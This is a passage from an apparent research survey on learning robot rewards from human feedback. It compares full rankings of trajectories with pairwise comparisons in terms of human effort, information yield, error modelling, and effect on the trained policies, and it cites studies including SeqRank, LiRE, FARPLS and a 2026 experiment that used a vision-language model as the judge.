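| K | Watched, ranking | Watched, comparisons | Judgements, ranking | Judgements, comparisons | Break-even $w/j$ |
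|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 6 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 28.3 | 22.2 | 14.1 | 0.44 |

These ratios favour ranking because they assume the person sorts efficiently and remembers every trajectory after one viewing. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, people clicked on six videos from most to least preferred. Someone who reconsiders all the remaining videos before each click makes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 judgements, which raises the break-even ratio to 0.96. The interface also had a button that restarted all six videos. About eight replays of single videos would cancel out the viewing time that ranking saves.

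With long videos, watching takes up most of the time, so a ranking should be much faster than pairwise comparisons, provided that people don't need many replays. The same is true of a physical robot, which has to perform each trajectory and then return to its starting position, although the person can't see two attempts side by side and has to rely more on memory. With very short clips the advantage may vanish. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. If the clips played side by side, watching took roughly 0.75 seconds per clip and judging took 2.5 seconds. That gives a ratio of watching to judging time of 0.30, which is almost exactly the break-even point for six clips. With written responses, people read instead of watching, so long responses favour a ranking, and a reader can glance back at a passage more quickly than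 a viewer can replay a video.

Comparing groups of trajectories can also reduce the number of judgements people make, even if they watch just as much. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) tested this with trajectories from a simulated household robot, where all the trajectories in a group came from the same reward weights. People made 50 comparisons between single trajectories, 25 between groups of two or 10 between groups of five, so each method showed them 100 trajectories. Other participants then judged whether the resulting behaviour suited the intended scenario better than behaviour meant for a different one. They judged that it did in 55% of cases for single trajectories, 65% for groups of two and 59% for groups of five. Fewer judgements gave results at least as good for the same amount of watching, though the study did not time the participants. The method needs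 a policy that can produce several trajectories from known weights on demand.

### Studies that timed people

No controlled study appears to have measured people's time or workload both when they rank robot trajectories and when they compare them in pairs. The closest timing evidence comes from medical imaging. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, had two technicians order 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled the image. Each technician did this once by comparing all 1,225 pairs and once with a sorting algorithm that chose each new pair based on the earlier answers.

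| | All pairs | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,225 | 209 on average |
| Seconds per comparison (one technician) | 1.23 | 3.17 |
| Total minutes (same technician) | 25.1 | 10.6 |
| Agreement between technicians (intraclass correlation) | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Sorting cut the number of comparisons by 83% but the total time by only 58%, because each comparison took 2.6 times as long. Jang and colleagues suggest that the technicians hurried when they knew they had more than a thousand pairs to compare. Another possible reason is that a sorting algorithm mostly pairs similar items, which are harder to tell apart. Farrell had earlier used sorting in *Efficient method for paired comparison* partly because it devotes more trials to close samples than to distant ones. If judgements within a ranking of six trajectories were slower by the same factor, ranking would save time only if watching a trajectory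 took more than twice as long as an ordinary judgement.

The experiment had just two participants, and a scan takes only a moment to view. Its baseline compared every possible pair, which no sensible reward-learning method would require. The experiment supports sorting as a way to get a complete order, but it can't show that a complete order is worth more than a smaller set of well-chosen pairs.

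Other fields have compared the two formats without settling which takes less effort. *Comparison of Two Psychophysical Methods for Image Color Quality Measurement* (2000) tested rank order against paired comparison and mentions earlier reports that the two give virtually the same results. If so, the method that takes less effort is the better one. For sound quality, Wickelmaier and colleagues, in *Methods for sound quality evaluation*, name the time required as the main disadvantage of paired comparison, but they like it because the judgements are simple and the experimenter can check them for consistency.

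In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), people took 30 to 40 seconds to answer each best–worst question, in which they picked the two extremes of a small set. Experts who annotated the expressions directly finished at least five times as fast. This suggests that many small questions can take more work than one large task, although the experts reported their own times and were not giving a ranking.

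Among studies of trajectories, *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) examines effort most carefully. Half of its 144 participants worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. Each participant tried four ways of teaching: giving an example, marking one attempt as good or bad, choosing the better of two attempts, and selecting the best part of an attempt. While teaching, they also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and the study treated slow reactions as a sign of mental load.

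For the lander, choosing between two videos took longer than flying the lander or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Participants also rated it as more effort than the thumbs, although the reaction times did not show this difference. Even a single comparison therefore takes more time and effort than people often assume. Koppol and colleagues put comparisons and rankings in one category, which they call sorting, but they tested it only with pairs. Their results suggest that the number of possible orders is a poor guide to how hard a ranking feels. They had expected effort to grow with the number of possible responses, which would make a ranking of six, which has 720 possible orders, very demanding. But participants found demonstrations among the easiest methods, even though demonstrations have far more possible responses than any other method tested.

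Several robot studies used only one format. *CRED* (2026) measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and asked participants how easy it was to choose between trajectories, but it varied only how an algorithm picked the pairs. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), people ranked nine-second videos of an arm handing over objects, and the study compared ways of learning from the rankings. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), users took an average of 5.5 minutes per task to train a physical robot to their satisfaction, with about three re-rankings and two corrections by hand. That time includes both kinds of feedback, so it doesn't show how long a ranking takes.

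### Why pairs are hard to judge

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied what makes pairwise comparisons hard. They watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can to a bin, then interviewed them. Each comparison took about 26 seconds.

Participants struggled to decide what they cared about. One first treated any collision with the can as serious, because the robot might then fail to pick it up. He changed his mind after seeing the robot push a can and still grasp it, so his earlier answers followed a different standard from his later ones. People also missed details, such as a slight bump against the table, and got bored, with one calling the work "incredibly tedious".

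FARPLS is a labelling tool meant to help with these difficulties. It shows contrasting pairs first, so people see the range of behaviour early. It also marks key moments in the videos, points out unusual features and repeats some questions to check whether the person is still paying attention. Lyu and colleagues gave the tool to 21 people and a plain interface with two videos to another 21. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

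| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Time per pair | 12 s | 16 s |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, and those in effort and confidence were not. It is possible to estimate whether the extra time was well spent. If every answer is equally likely to be wrong and the errors are independent, 79% agreement on repeats means that 88% of answers are right, and 89% agreement means that 94% are. An answer then carries 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, an increase of 43% for 39% more time. By this measure the two interfaces gave about the same information per minute. (Consistent answers can still be wrong, for example if the person always overlooks the same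 thing.)

Of the 21 people who used the plain interface, 18 paid no attention to power use and 14 paid none to contact force, which are hard to see in a video, but 8 also ignored the angle at which the arm held the can and 7 ignored its speed. Most were still fairly confident in their labels, though a learner can't recover a person's preference about a feature that the person ignored.

It is unclear whether rankings would make these problems better or worse. Showing six videos on one screen lets people see the range of behaviour at once, which might help them settle on a standard, but it also leaves them less attention for each video. The plain interface gives a time target for anyone who wants to test this. At 12 seconds per pair, 7.1 comparisons take about 83 seconds. If six videos each run for eight seconds, the maximum in the study, watching them one after another takes 48 seconds and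 leaves 35 seconds for about ten judgements, with no replays.

### Keeping the best one on the screen

People can also have less to watch if the learner uses the same trajectory in more than one comparison. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced SeqRank, which does this, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They object to asking for complete rankings because people then have to remember many trajectories at once, so SeqRank asks only about pairs and infers part of the ranking.

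In the sequential version of SeqRank, the person compares each new trajectory with the previous one. In the root version, they compare it with the best one so far. Either way, $N$ answers involve $N + 1$ trajectories instead of $2N$. SeqRank then adds every pair that follows by transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it records that A beats C.

Suppose the robot arm's recordings appear in the order C, B, D, A, and the person makes no mistakes. In the sequential version, the person compares C with B, B with D, and D with A. B wins the first two comparisons and A wins the last, and no other pair's order can be inferred. In the root version, B beats C and then D, and A then beats B. A must therefore also be better than C and D, so three answers give the order of five of the six pairs, all except C and D.

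Hwang and colleagues call the number of pairs per answer feedback efficiency. For the root version it is easy to work out. If the trajectories come in random order, the $m$-th is the best so far with probability $1/m$, in which case it beats all $m-1$ earlier ones. Otherwise it loses to the current best and yields one pair. The expected total for $M$ trajectories is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{M} \left(\frac{1}{m}(m-1) + \frac{m-1}{m}\right) = 2(M - H_M),$$

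which approaches two pairs per answer. The sequential version approaches 1.392. The formula happens to be the same as the one for the value of a full ranking in comparisons, but here it counts pairs and says nothing about information. Training on the inferred pairs only gives more weight to wide gaps, and a learner that counts them as separate answers will be overconfident, as with rank-breaking.

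Later answers in the root version also give the learner less information. The fiftieth trajectory has only a 2% chance of being the best so far, so even an error-free answer provides 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question whose two answers are equally likely. But these questions should be easy to answer. In a run of 100 trajectories, the best one changes only about four times, so the person soon knows it well and has one new video to watch per question.

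In simulations with the same number of error-free answers, the root version raised the average reward by 29% over independent pairs on five walking and running tasks, and the average success rate by 25% on six robot-arm tasks. The sequential version raised them by 10% and 1%. In a block-placing task on a real robot arm, with 800 answers, success rates were 34% for independent pairs, 41% for the sequential version and 51% for the root version.

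Hwang and colleagues also recruited 35 people. Five trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers, and the others improved an already trained one with 20. Participants rated their satisfaction from one to five, with higher scores also meaning less stress. They gave independent pairs 2.20, the sequential version 3.00 and the root version 3.93, and found it convenient to compare everything with their favourite. This is direct evidence that people prefer some sequences of pairwise questions to others, but the study did not test ranking several trajectories at once.

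### Inserting each trajectory into a sorted list

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) build a complete ranking from pairwise questions. Their method, LiRE, keeps a sorted list and places each new trajectory by binary search, in which the person repeatedly compares it with the trajectory in the middle of the remaining range.

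Suppose the list for the robot arm is D, C, B, A, from worst to best, and in a new recording, E, the arm goes round the box a little higher than it does in A.

1. The person compares E with C and prefers E. E must belong somewhere above C.
2. They compare E with B and again prefer E.
3. They compare E with A and prefer A, so E goes between B and A.

Three answers are enough to rank E against all four recordings, since E must also be better than D. The number of questions saved grows with the length of the list. With 15 trajectories in the list, four answers are enough to rank a new one against all 15. If the person finds the new trajectory and one in the list equally good, the search stops early and the two are grouped as ties.

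In Choi and colleagues' simulations, each list used 100 answers and ended up with about nine groups. Because ties were common, each trajectory needed only about two comparisons. Each answer yielded an average of 11.3 pairs of trajectories, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank on the same tasks.

A person will probably have to watch two videos for each answer, whether the answers build a list or compare independent pairs. A list built from 100 answers contains only about 47 trajectories, compared with 200 in 100 independent pairs, but nobody can remember 47 videos of similar movements. LiRE extracts more training pairs from each answer but doesn't reduce the effort of answering.

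The simulations used 500 error-free answers for each of eight robot-arm tasks. Choi and colleagues trained the reward on every pair from the lists, using either the Bradley–Terry formula or a linear version that replaces the exponential of each predicted return with the return itself. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks. With the true reward, the average was 86%.

| Formula and passes through the data | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
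|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 300 | 40% | 46% |
| Linear, 300 | 54% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry, 5,000 | 57% | 75% |

Ranked lists did better in every row, but part of the gain may come from extra training. The lists turn 500 answers into about 5,700 pairs, so each pass through them involves about eleven times as much training. With the Bradley–Terry formula, independent pairs after 5,000 passes did better than ranked lists after 300 (57% against 46%), although both had processed a broadly similar number of pairs. When both had 5,000 passes, the lists were clearly ahead. None of the tests used only the pairs that LiRE had asked about, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from the inferred pairs and how much from asking about the same trajectories repeatedly.

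In Choi and colleagues' human experiment, one of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a task where the robot presses a button from above.

| Formula | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 38% | 41% | 78% |
| Linear | 43% | 74% | 91% |

LiRE's advantage was large, but the experiment covered a single task and the only labeller was one of LiRE's designers. The experiment shows that a person's answers can produce a usable list, but not how tiring the process is for someone with no stake in the result.

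### How one wrong answer spreads

A mistake spoils only one label when pairs are independent, but it can spoil many in a sorted list. Suppose a new trajectory is better than all 15 in the list. LiRE first asks the person to compare it with the eighth, and the person clicks the wrong button. The search continues among the seven worst. The person answers the next three questions correctly, so the trajectory ends up just below the eighth. One wrong answer out of four has placed it below eight trajectories that it should be above, which makes eight of its 15 pairs wrong.

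The misplaced trajectory can cause further errors. It now sits in the middle of the list, so LiRE compares the next trajectory with it first. Because the misplaced one is actually the best of all, a correct answer will put the new one in the lower half, even if the new one belongs near the top.

Mistakes in comparing similar trajectories do less harm. If the new trajectory belonged just above the eighth, the same wrong answer would put it just below, and only one pair would be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most mistakes are of this kind, because people seldom confuse trajectories with very different returns. Slips of the finger and lapses of attention can happen on any pair, so they can put many more pairs in the wrong order.

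Choi and colleagues tested the harsher kind by reversing each strict answer with a fixed probability of up to 30%, however different the two trajectories were. On both tasks they tried, the success rate fell less with LiRE than with independent pairs. On the lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% of answers reversed still did better than independent pairs with none reversed. Wrong placements evidently harmed the trained policies less than the example suggests, perhaps because each trajectory also appears in many correct pairs.

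Sorting also loses the practical advantage that many people can answer independent pairs at once. *Hybrid-MST* (2018) puts a typical comparison of video quality at about 15 seconds, so nine comparisons take one person about 135 seconds, but nine people working at the same time can finish them in about 15. In LiRE, each question depends on the previous answer, which Choi and colleagues list as a limitation. Several people could build separate lists at the same time, but no answers would then link one list to another.

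## When people do not rank as the model assumes

A ranking of six trajectories is worth about seven comparisons when people rank as the Plackett–Luce model describes. But people may get careless towards the bottom of a list, or treat two nearly identical trajectories as one option. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Separate comparisons avoid some of these problems because the person makes only one choice at a time and sees no third trajectory. Rank-breaking also avoids some of them because it uses only the order of each pair.

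### Less care over the lower places

Economists have long asked people to rank products in surveys, and they usually fit the Plackett–Luce model under the name rank-ordered logit, as the Stata manual notes. If the model is right, ignoring the lower ranks should make the estimates less precise but otherwise change them little. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, review evidence that this prediction often fails. Chapman and Staelin (1982) found that the estimates changed with the number of ranks used. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrank towards zero with each rank added, as if people answered more randomly further down the list.

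One remedy is to use only the top ranks, by keeping the first few factors of the Plackett–Luce formula. A learner that works with pairs must still compare each top trajectory with everything below it, because comparing the top trajectories only with each other can bias the estimates. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an example with three items of strengths 14, 5 and 1, where only the order of the top two is recorded. The item of strength 5 should beat the item of strength 1 in 83% of comparisons, but it wins only 56% of the recorded ones.

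The other remedy, from Hausman and Ruud, gives each pick its own inverse temperature $\beta_m$, with $\beta_1 = 1$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{m=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\beta_m J(\tau_m)}}{\sum_{j=m}^{K} e^{\beta_m J(\tau_j)}}.$$

If $\beta_2$ is estimated at 0.5, the person was half as consistent in choosing second place as in choosing first. Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992) allowed for a larger change, in which people use different criteria for different places.

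Yan and Yoo offer another explanation for the shrinking estimates. People may be perfectly consistent but have errors that don't follow the Gumbel distribution. The table shows why it matters which explanation is right, by giving the differences in return that each method would estimate from unlimited rankings of three trajectories, A, B and C. In the first case, the errors are Gumbel but the person's inverse temperature falls to 0.5 for the second pick. In the second case, the person ranks consistently but has normal errors. The last row follows from the pairwise probabilities in each case.

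| Method | A–B, careless second pick | B–C, careless second pick | A–B, normal errors | B–C, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Best-of-3 choice only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Full ranking (Plackett–Luce) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Rank-breaking, all pairs | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The overall scale of the returns doesn't affect which policy is best, so the estimates only need to make the difference between A and B equal to the difference between B and C. When the person is careless, the full ranking makes the first difference look 1.6 times as large as the second. Rank-breaking does slightly better, and using only the favourite makes them equal. With normal errors, however, using only the favourite is the least accurate method, the full ranking is nearly right, and rank-breaking is exactly right because the errors are symmetric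 and the returns evenly spaced. Discarding the lower ranks can therefore do harm if people were ranking consistently.

The usual tests don't separate the two explanations well. Yan and Yoo simulated samples of 300 people who ranked three options consistently. With Gumbel errors, the standard test wrongly found inconsistency in the intended 5% of samples. With normal errors, it did so in 54%, and the average estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.67. In a version with five options, the estimates for the second, third and fourth picks fell from 0.82 to 0.72 to 0.64, as they would if attention faded. Including all the ranks reduced all three feature weights from about 1.10 to 0.90. Because the weights shrank by the same proportion, a policy trained on the resulting reward would be the same.

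Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, tested the two explanations on real rankings by fitting the rank-ordered probit, a model with normal errors. In one dataset, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The lower ranks looked noisier under Plackett–Luce, but under the probit model the extra noise was no longer statistically significant. There may have been too few students to detect it. In the second dataset, 903 rankings of four hypothetical vehicles by minibus operators in Hong Kong, the extra noise remained significant under the probit model but was much smaller than under Plackett–Luce. People probably do take less care over the lower places, but by a smaller margin than the early studies suggested.

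Loss of care over the lower places affects rankings more than separate comparisons, which have no lower places, although people can also tire during a long series of comparisons. The loss could be greater with trajectories than with products described in a few words, because videos of a robot are harder to keep in mind.

### From the best down or from the worst up

Plackett–Luce assumes that people start with the best trajectory. Someone might instead reject the worst first, with probability proportional to $e^{-J}$, then the worst of the rest, and so on. For returns of 3, 0 and 0, the probability of a given correct order is

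$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 2} \times \frac12 = 0.455 \ \text{ from the best down,}$$

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-3}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} = 0.465 \ \text{ from the worst up.}$$

*Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* lists this lack of reversibility among the less desirable features of models based on Luce's choice axiom. A model that adds normal errors to the returns and then sorts them is reversible, because the normal distribution is symmetric.

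The error is usually small for reward learning. Suppose the true returns are 2, 1 and 0 and people rank from the worst up, but the learner fits the ordinary Plackett–Luce formula. With unlimited data, it would estimate returns of 1.89, 0.89 and 0. Rank-breaking with equal weights makes no error. The order of A and B is settled when the person first picks either one, and the odds in favour of A are $e^{J(A) - J(B)}$ whether the person is choosing the best or rejecting the worst. The pair therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model even if the person alternates between the two ends of the list.

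In *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst*, Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017) had 822 Polish students rank four holidays at a time. In some sessions the students always picked the best remaining holiday, and in others they alternated between best and worst. The two formats showed 86.4% agreement in how often each complete order occurred. When students could choose their own method, they picked best-first throughout in 73% of rankings and used best–worst–best in 11%. Students may not have decided in the order they clicked, but it is at least reasonable to assume that people rank best-first.

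Giergiczny and colleagues then took the same rankings and analysed them as if they had come from the other format.

| How students ranked | Analysed as | Inverse temperature, second pick | Inverse temperature, third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | Best first | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Best first | Best–worst–best | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Best–worst–best | Best first | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Best–worst–best | Best–worst–best | 1.02 | 0.56 |

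The first pick has an inverse temperature of 1 in every row. The apparent carelessness depends almost entirely on the formula rather than on how the students ranked, which supports Yan and Yoo's suspicion that much of it comes from the model. But a different noise level for each pick did not fully explain the students' rankings. The feature weights also changed from pick to pick, which could distort a learned reward in a way that changes which policy is best.

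### Two copies of the same thing

Suppose a person finds A (round the box) and B (over the box) equally good, so each has a one-half chance of coming first. Now add A′, a near-copy of A. Under Luce's choice axiom, A, A′ and B are three equally good options, so B's chance of coming first falls to one third. A real person would see only two ways of doing the task and would still put B first about half the time. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses this problem of duplicates for robot trajectories. The problem matters for reward learning because trajectories recorded from one policy are often nearly alike.

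In the sorting account, A and A′ share the same error, so they are always next to each other in the ranking. B comes first half the time and last half the time, but never in the middle. Let $b$ be the return that Plackett–Luce gives to B, with A and A′ at zero. Leaving out constants, the average log-likelihood of a ranking is

$$\frac{b}{2} - \log(2 + e^b) - \frac12 \log(1 + e^b).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $2x^2 + x - 2 = 0$ for $x = e^b$, so $x = 0.78$ and $b = -0.25$. The fitted reward is therefore lower for B than for A, although the person likes them equally. Fitting to favourites alone produces the opposite error, because B wins half the time and A a quarter of the time, which gives $b = \log 2 = 0.69$. With five near-copies and B on the screen, the errors grow to −0.65 for full rankings and +1.61 for favourites.

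Rank-breaking with equal weights gives the right answer. B ranks above A in half of the rankings and above A′ in half, and A and A′ each rank above the other half the time, so all three pairwise probabilities are one half and the fitted returns are equal. The $2/m$ weights that recover lost information under Plackett–Luce would bring the error back. Some of B's losses happen at the second pick, which gets a higher weight than the first, so B's fitted return would be −0.22.

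Rank-breaking works here because adding A′ doesn't change how often the person ranks A above B. If a third trajectory affects that judgement, rank-breaking fails too. For example, seeing D push through the box might make the person more worried about collisions and change how they order A and B. Asking them to compare A and B separately would avoid this problem.

Near-copies can also mislead a learner that uses separate comparisons. Suppose A′ is like A except that it stays slightly lower, which makes its return 0.1 higher. Bradley–Terry predicts that the person will prefer A′ to A 52.5% of the time. Someone who watches them side by side may notice the difference and prefer A′ 95% of the time, which under the model would require a difference in return of 2.9. Comparisons of A and A′ with B would suggest a much smaller difference, so no set of returns can fit all three pairs.

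A better model of errors would help with both formats. Stata's rank-ordered probit command estimates how the errors of different options are correlated, so near-copies can share most of their error. *A Framework for analyzing rank ordered panel data* (2006) similarly applies a nested logit model, which groups related options, to rankings of cars by households in Shanghai. These models let the learner use the whole ranking without treating near-copies as independent, but the learner has to estimate the correlations or know which trajectories belong together.

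### Ties and missing preferences

A forced ranking gives the person no way to report a tie. If they order tied trajectories at random, the learner will still infer roughly equal returns for them after enough rankings. If they click on whichever tied video is further left, the learner may infer a preference that only reflects screen position, unless the videos appear in random order.

Incomparable trajectories are harder to deal with. Jiang and Nicholls (2024) argue in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* that a missing preference differs from an uncertain one. They studied lists of bishops who witnessed twelfth-century legal documents. A model in which some bishops had no rank relative to others fitted the lists better than well-known models that put every bishop in a single order.

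The arm example shows how a ranking can hide that a person can't compare two trajectories. Suppose B⁺ is a slightly lower version of B. The person always prefers B⁺ to B but can't compare either with C, because they can't weigh height against C's failure to reach the goal. Three orders put B⁺ above B: C, B⁺, B; B⁺, C, B; and B⁺, B, C. If these are equally likely, C loses to B⁺ in two thirds of the rankings and beats B in two thirds. To the learner, C looks slightly worse than B⁺ and slightly better than B.

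If the person instead compares the trajectories in pairs and guesses whenever they have no preference, C will beat both B and B⁺ half the time. Under the model, this implies that B and B⁺ are equally good, yet the person always prefers B⁺ to B. The contradiction shows that the model is missing something, even without an "About Equal" button, but the learner would need repeated answers to detect it.

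### Preferences that go round in a circle

A person can also have definite preferences that no ranking can express. Suppose three recordings clear the box by 1, 2 and 3 cm and take 10, 12 and 14 seconds. The person ignores a difference of 1 cm and chooses the faster recording, but when the difference is 2 cm they choose the one with more clearance. They therefore prefer the first recording to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. To rank the three, they would have to go against one of these preferences, and the ranking would not show that they had done so.

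Separate comparisons can reveal the cycle, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model hides it. Each recording has one win and one loss, so the fitted returns are equal, as they would be if the person were indifferent. The learner therefore has to look for cycles before fitting the model. A single cycle is weak evidence because equally good trajectories produce one a quarter of the time by chance. Repeating the questions gives stronger evidence. Under Bradley–Terry, a cycle in a given direction has a probability of at most 1/8, so if the person answers the three questions three times, the probability of getting the same cycle each time, in either direction, is at most 1/256.

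SeqRank and LiRE can lose this advantage, because they infer some preferences instead of collecting them from the person. No reward function can fit a cycle in either format, because returns are numbers. If A's return is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. But comparisons can reveal the cycle to the designer, who might then add a feature or ask the person what they care about.

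### Preferences that are almost certain

Even when people rank as the model assumes, small changes in near-certain preferences can greatly change the model's other predictions. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses when this happens and argues that longer rankings make it less severe.

Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The odds that A beats B are 99 × 1/49 = 2.02, a probability of 0.67. Now suppose two training runs miss the 99% figure by 1% in opposite directions.

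| Learned probability that A beats C | Predicted probability that A beats B |
|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.501 |
| 0.9900 | 0.669 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 |

(Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the last case, but their formula gives 0.995.) The two runs would look almost the same on the training data but disagree completely about A and B. Writing $p_{AC}$ for the probability that A beats C, and holding the other input fixed, their formula for the rate of change simplifies to

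$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}(1 - p_{AB})}{p_{AC}(1 - p_{AC})}.$$

In the middle row this factor is 22, so a small error in the input becomes 22 times as large in the output. The amplification is greatest when the learned preference is nearly certain but the predicted one is not.

Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the rate can be arbitrarily high in any pairwise model where the probability of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two scores, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and treats the options symmetrically. Replacing Gumbel errors with normal ones therefore doesn't remove the problem.

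Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce can be compared by the share of combinations of two input probabilities that make the output change faster than a chosen rate. For a rate of 2, this share is 7.4% for Bradley–Terry and at most 4.2% for Plackett–Luce with three or more items. The share is provably always smaller for Plackett–Luce, and it shrinks further as the rankings get longer.

This doesn't show that a reward learned from rankings is more robust. Bradley–Terry outputs the probability that one trajectory beats another, while Plackett–Luce outputs the probability of a whole ranking, which is much smaller. With six equally good trajectories, each ranking has a probability of 1/720, so that probability can fall by at most 1/720. A learner that uses a fitted Plackett–Luce model to predict whether A beats B applies the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, so the prediction is just as sensitive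 to the other two pairs.

Rankings may still help because anyone who ranks A, B and C also says whether A is better than B, so the learner no longer has to infer this from two extreme probabilities. A separate comparison of A and B would give the learner the same information. Xu and Kankanhalli also mention weakening very strong preferences in the model, which makes the model more robust but less faithful to what people said.

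Xu and Kankanhalli trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented pairwise preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of comparisons between the two, the second was preferred to the third in a share that varied from 0 to 100%, and the first and third were never compared. As that share changed, the trained model's preference between the first and third animals jumped from near 0 to near 1. Some of the large jumps happened outside the regions where the theory predicted them, which they suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in training. They did not train a model on rankings of all three animals, so the experiment can't show whether rankings would have made the jumps smaller.

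## Whether the choice changes the trained policy

A better estimate of the reward doesn't always produce a better policy. The robot arm's true weights, (−2, −1, 2), and the wrong ones from the earlier example, (−1, −2, 1), rank B and C in opposite orders, but both give A the highest return of the four recordings. If the arm could produce only those four trajectories, a policy trained on either set of weights would choose A. Finding out whether the format matters in practice requires training policies on rewards learned from each format.

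Few researchers have tested whether the choice changes the trained policy. Brown and colleagues trained their T-REX policies only on pairs, and Palan and colleagues compared rankings with favourites by measuring how well the learner recovered simulated people's reward weights. Experiments that do compare policies can vary what the judge has to do (rank several trajectories or compare two) or which formula the learner fits to the same answers. These two changes are easy to confuse. For example, LiRE, which builds ranked lists from pairwise questions, led to better policies than independent pairs did. But *Listwise Reward Estimation* explains that the method trains on the lists with a pairwise loss, so the gain can't be due to a listwise likelihood.

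### Three robot tasks with a model as judge

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs varied both things in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026). A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text), to compare single images from the robot's attempts and judge which showed more progress.

Each run had 200 rounds, and the robot made one attempt of up to 500 steps in each. For the first 18 rounds, it explored without any reward. In each of the other 182, the learner drew images at random from everything recorded so far and asked the judge four questions. It then updated the reward network and trained the policy on the new reward with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

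In some runs the judge ranked three, four or five images per question, and the learner fitted these rankings either with the Plackett–Luce formula or by rank-breaking. In other runs the judge compared two images, either in a single call or with the RL-VLM-F method, which uses one call to describe the images and another to choose between them. The table gives the final policies' success rates, averaged over five random seeds. The last column averages the three tasks.

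| Question and formula | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 3, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Rank 4, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Rank 5, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Rank 3, rank-breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Rank 4, rank-breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Rank 5, rank-breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
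| Compare 2, one call | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| Compare 2, RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |
| True reward, no judge | 86% | 100% | 88% | 91% |

The two formulas did about equally well. Rank-breaking had the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons and Plackett–Luce in three. Only one difference looked significant. On Button Press with five images, Plackett–Luce scored 26% and rank-breaking 7% (p = 0.045). One such result in nine tests is not surprising, and correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues nevertheless take the Button Press result as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help.

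The information calculation would lead us to expect a null result. For equally good items, rank-breaking keeps 96% of the information in a ranking of three and 92% in a ranking of five, and a loss that small would be very hard to detect in five runs. The experiment could also have missed much larger effects. In the Door Close runs with five images, scores varied so much between seeds that the average difference between the formulas would have had to exceed about 85 percentage points to be significant, even without the correction.

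More surprisingly, rankings did no better than pairs. A ranking of five trajectories can provide as much information as 5.4 pairwise comparisons, and every method used the same number of questions, so the learners with rankings should have had far more information. Yet on Drawer Open, pairwise questions scored 92% and 89%, while the best Plackett–Luce result was 86%. Rankings of five that were broken into pairs also reached 89%. The task left little room for improvement, since a policy trained on the true reward scored only 86%.

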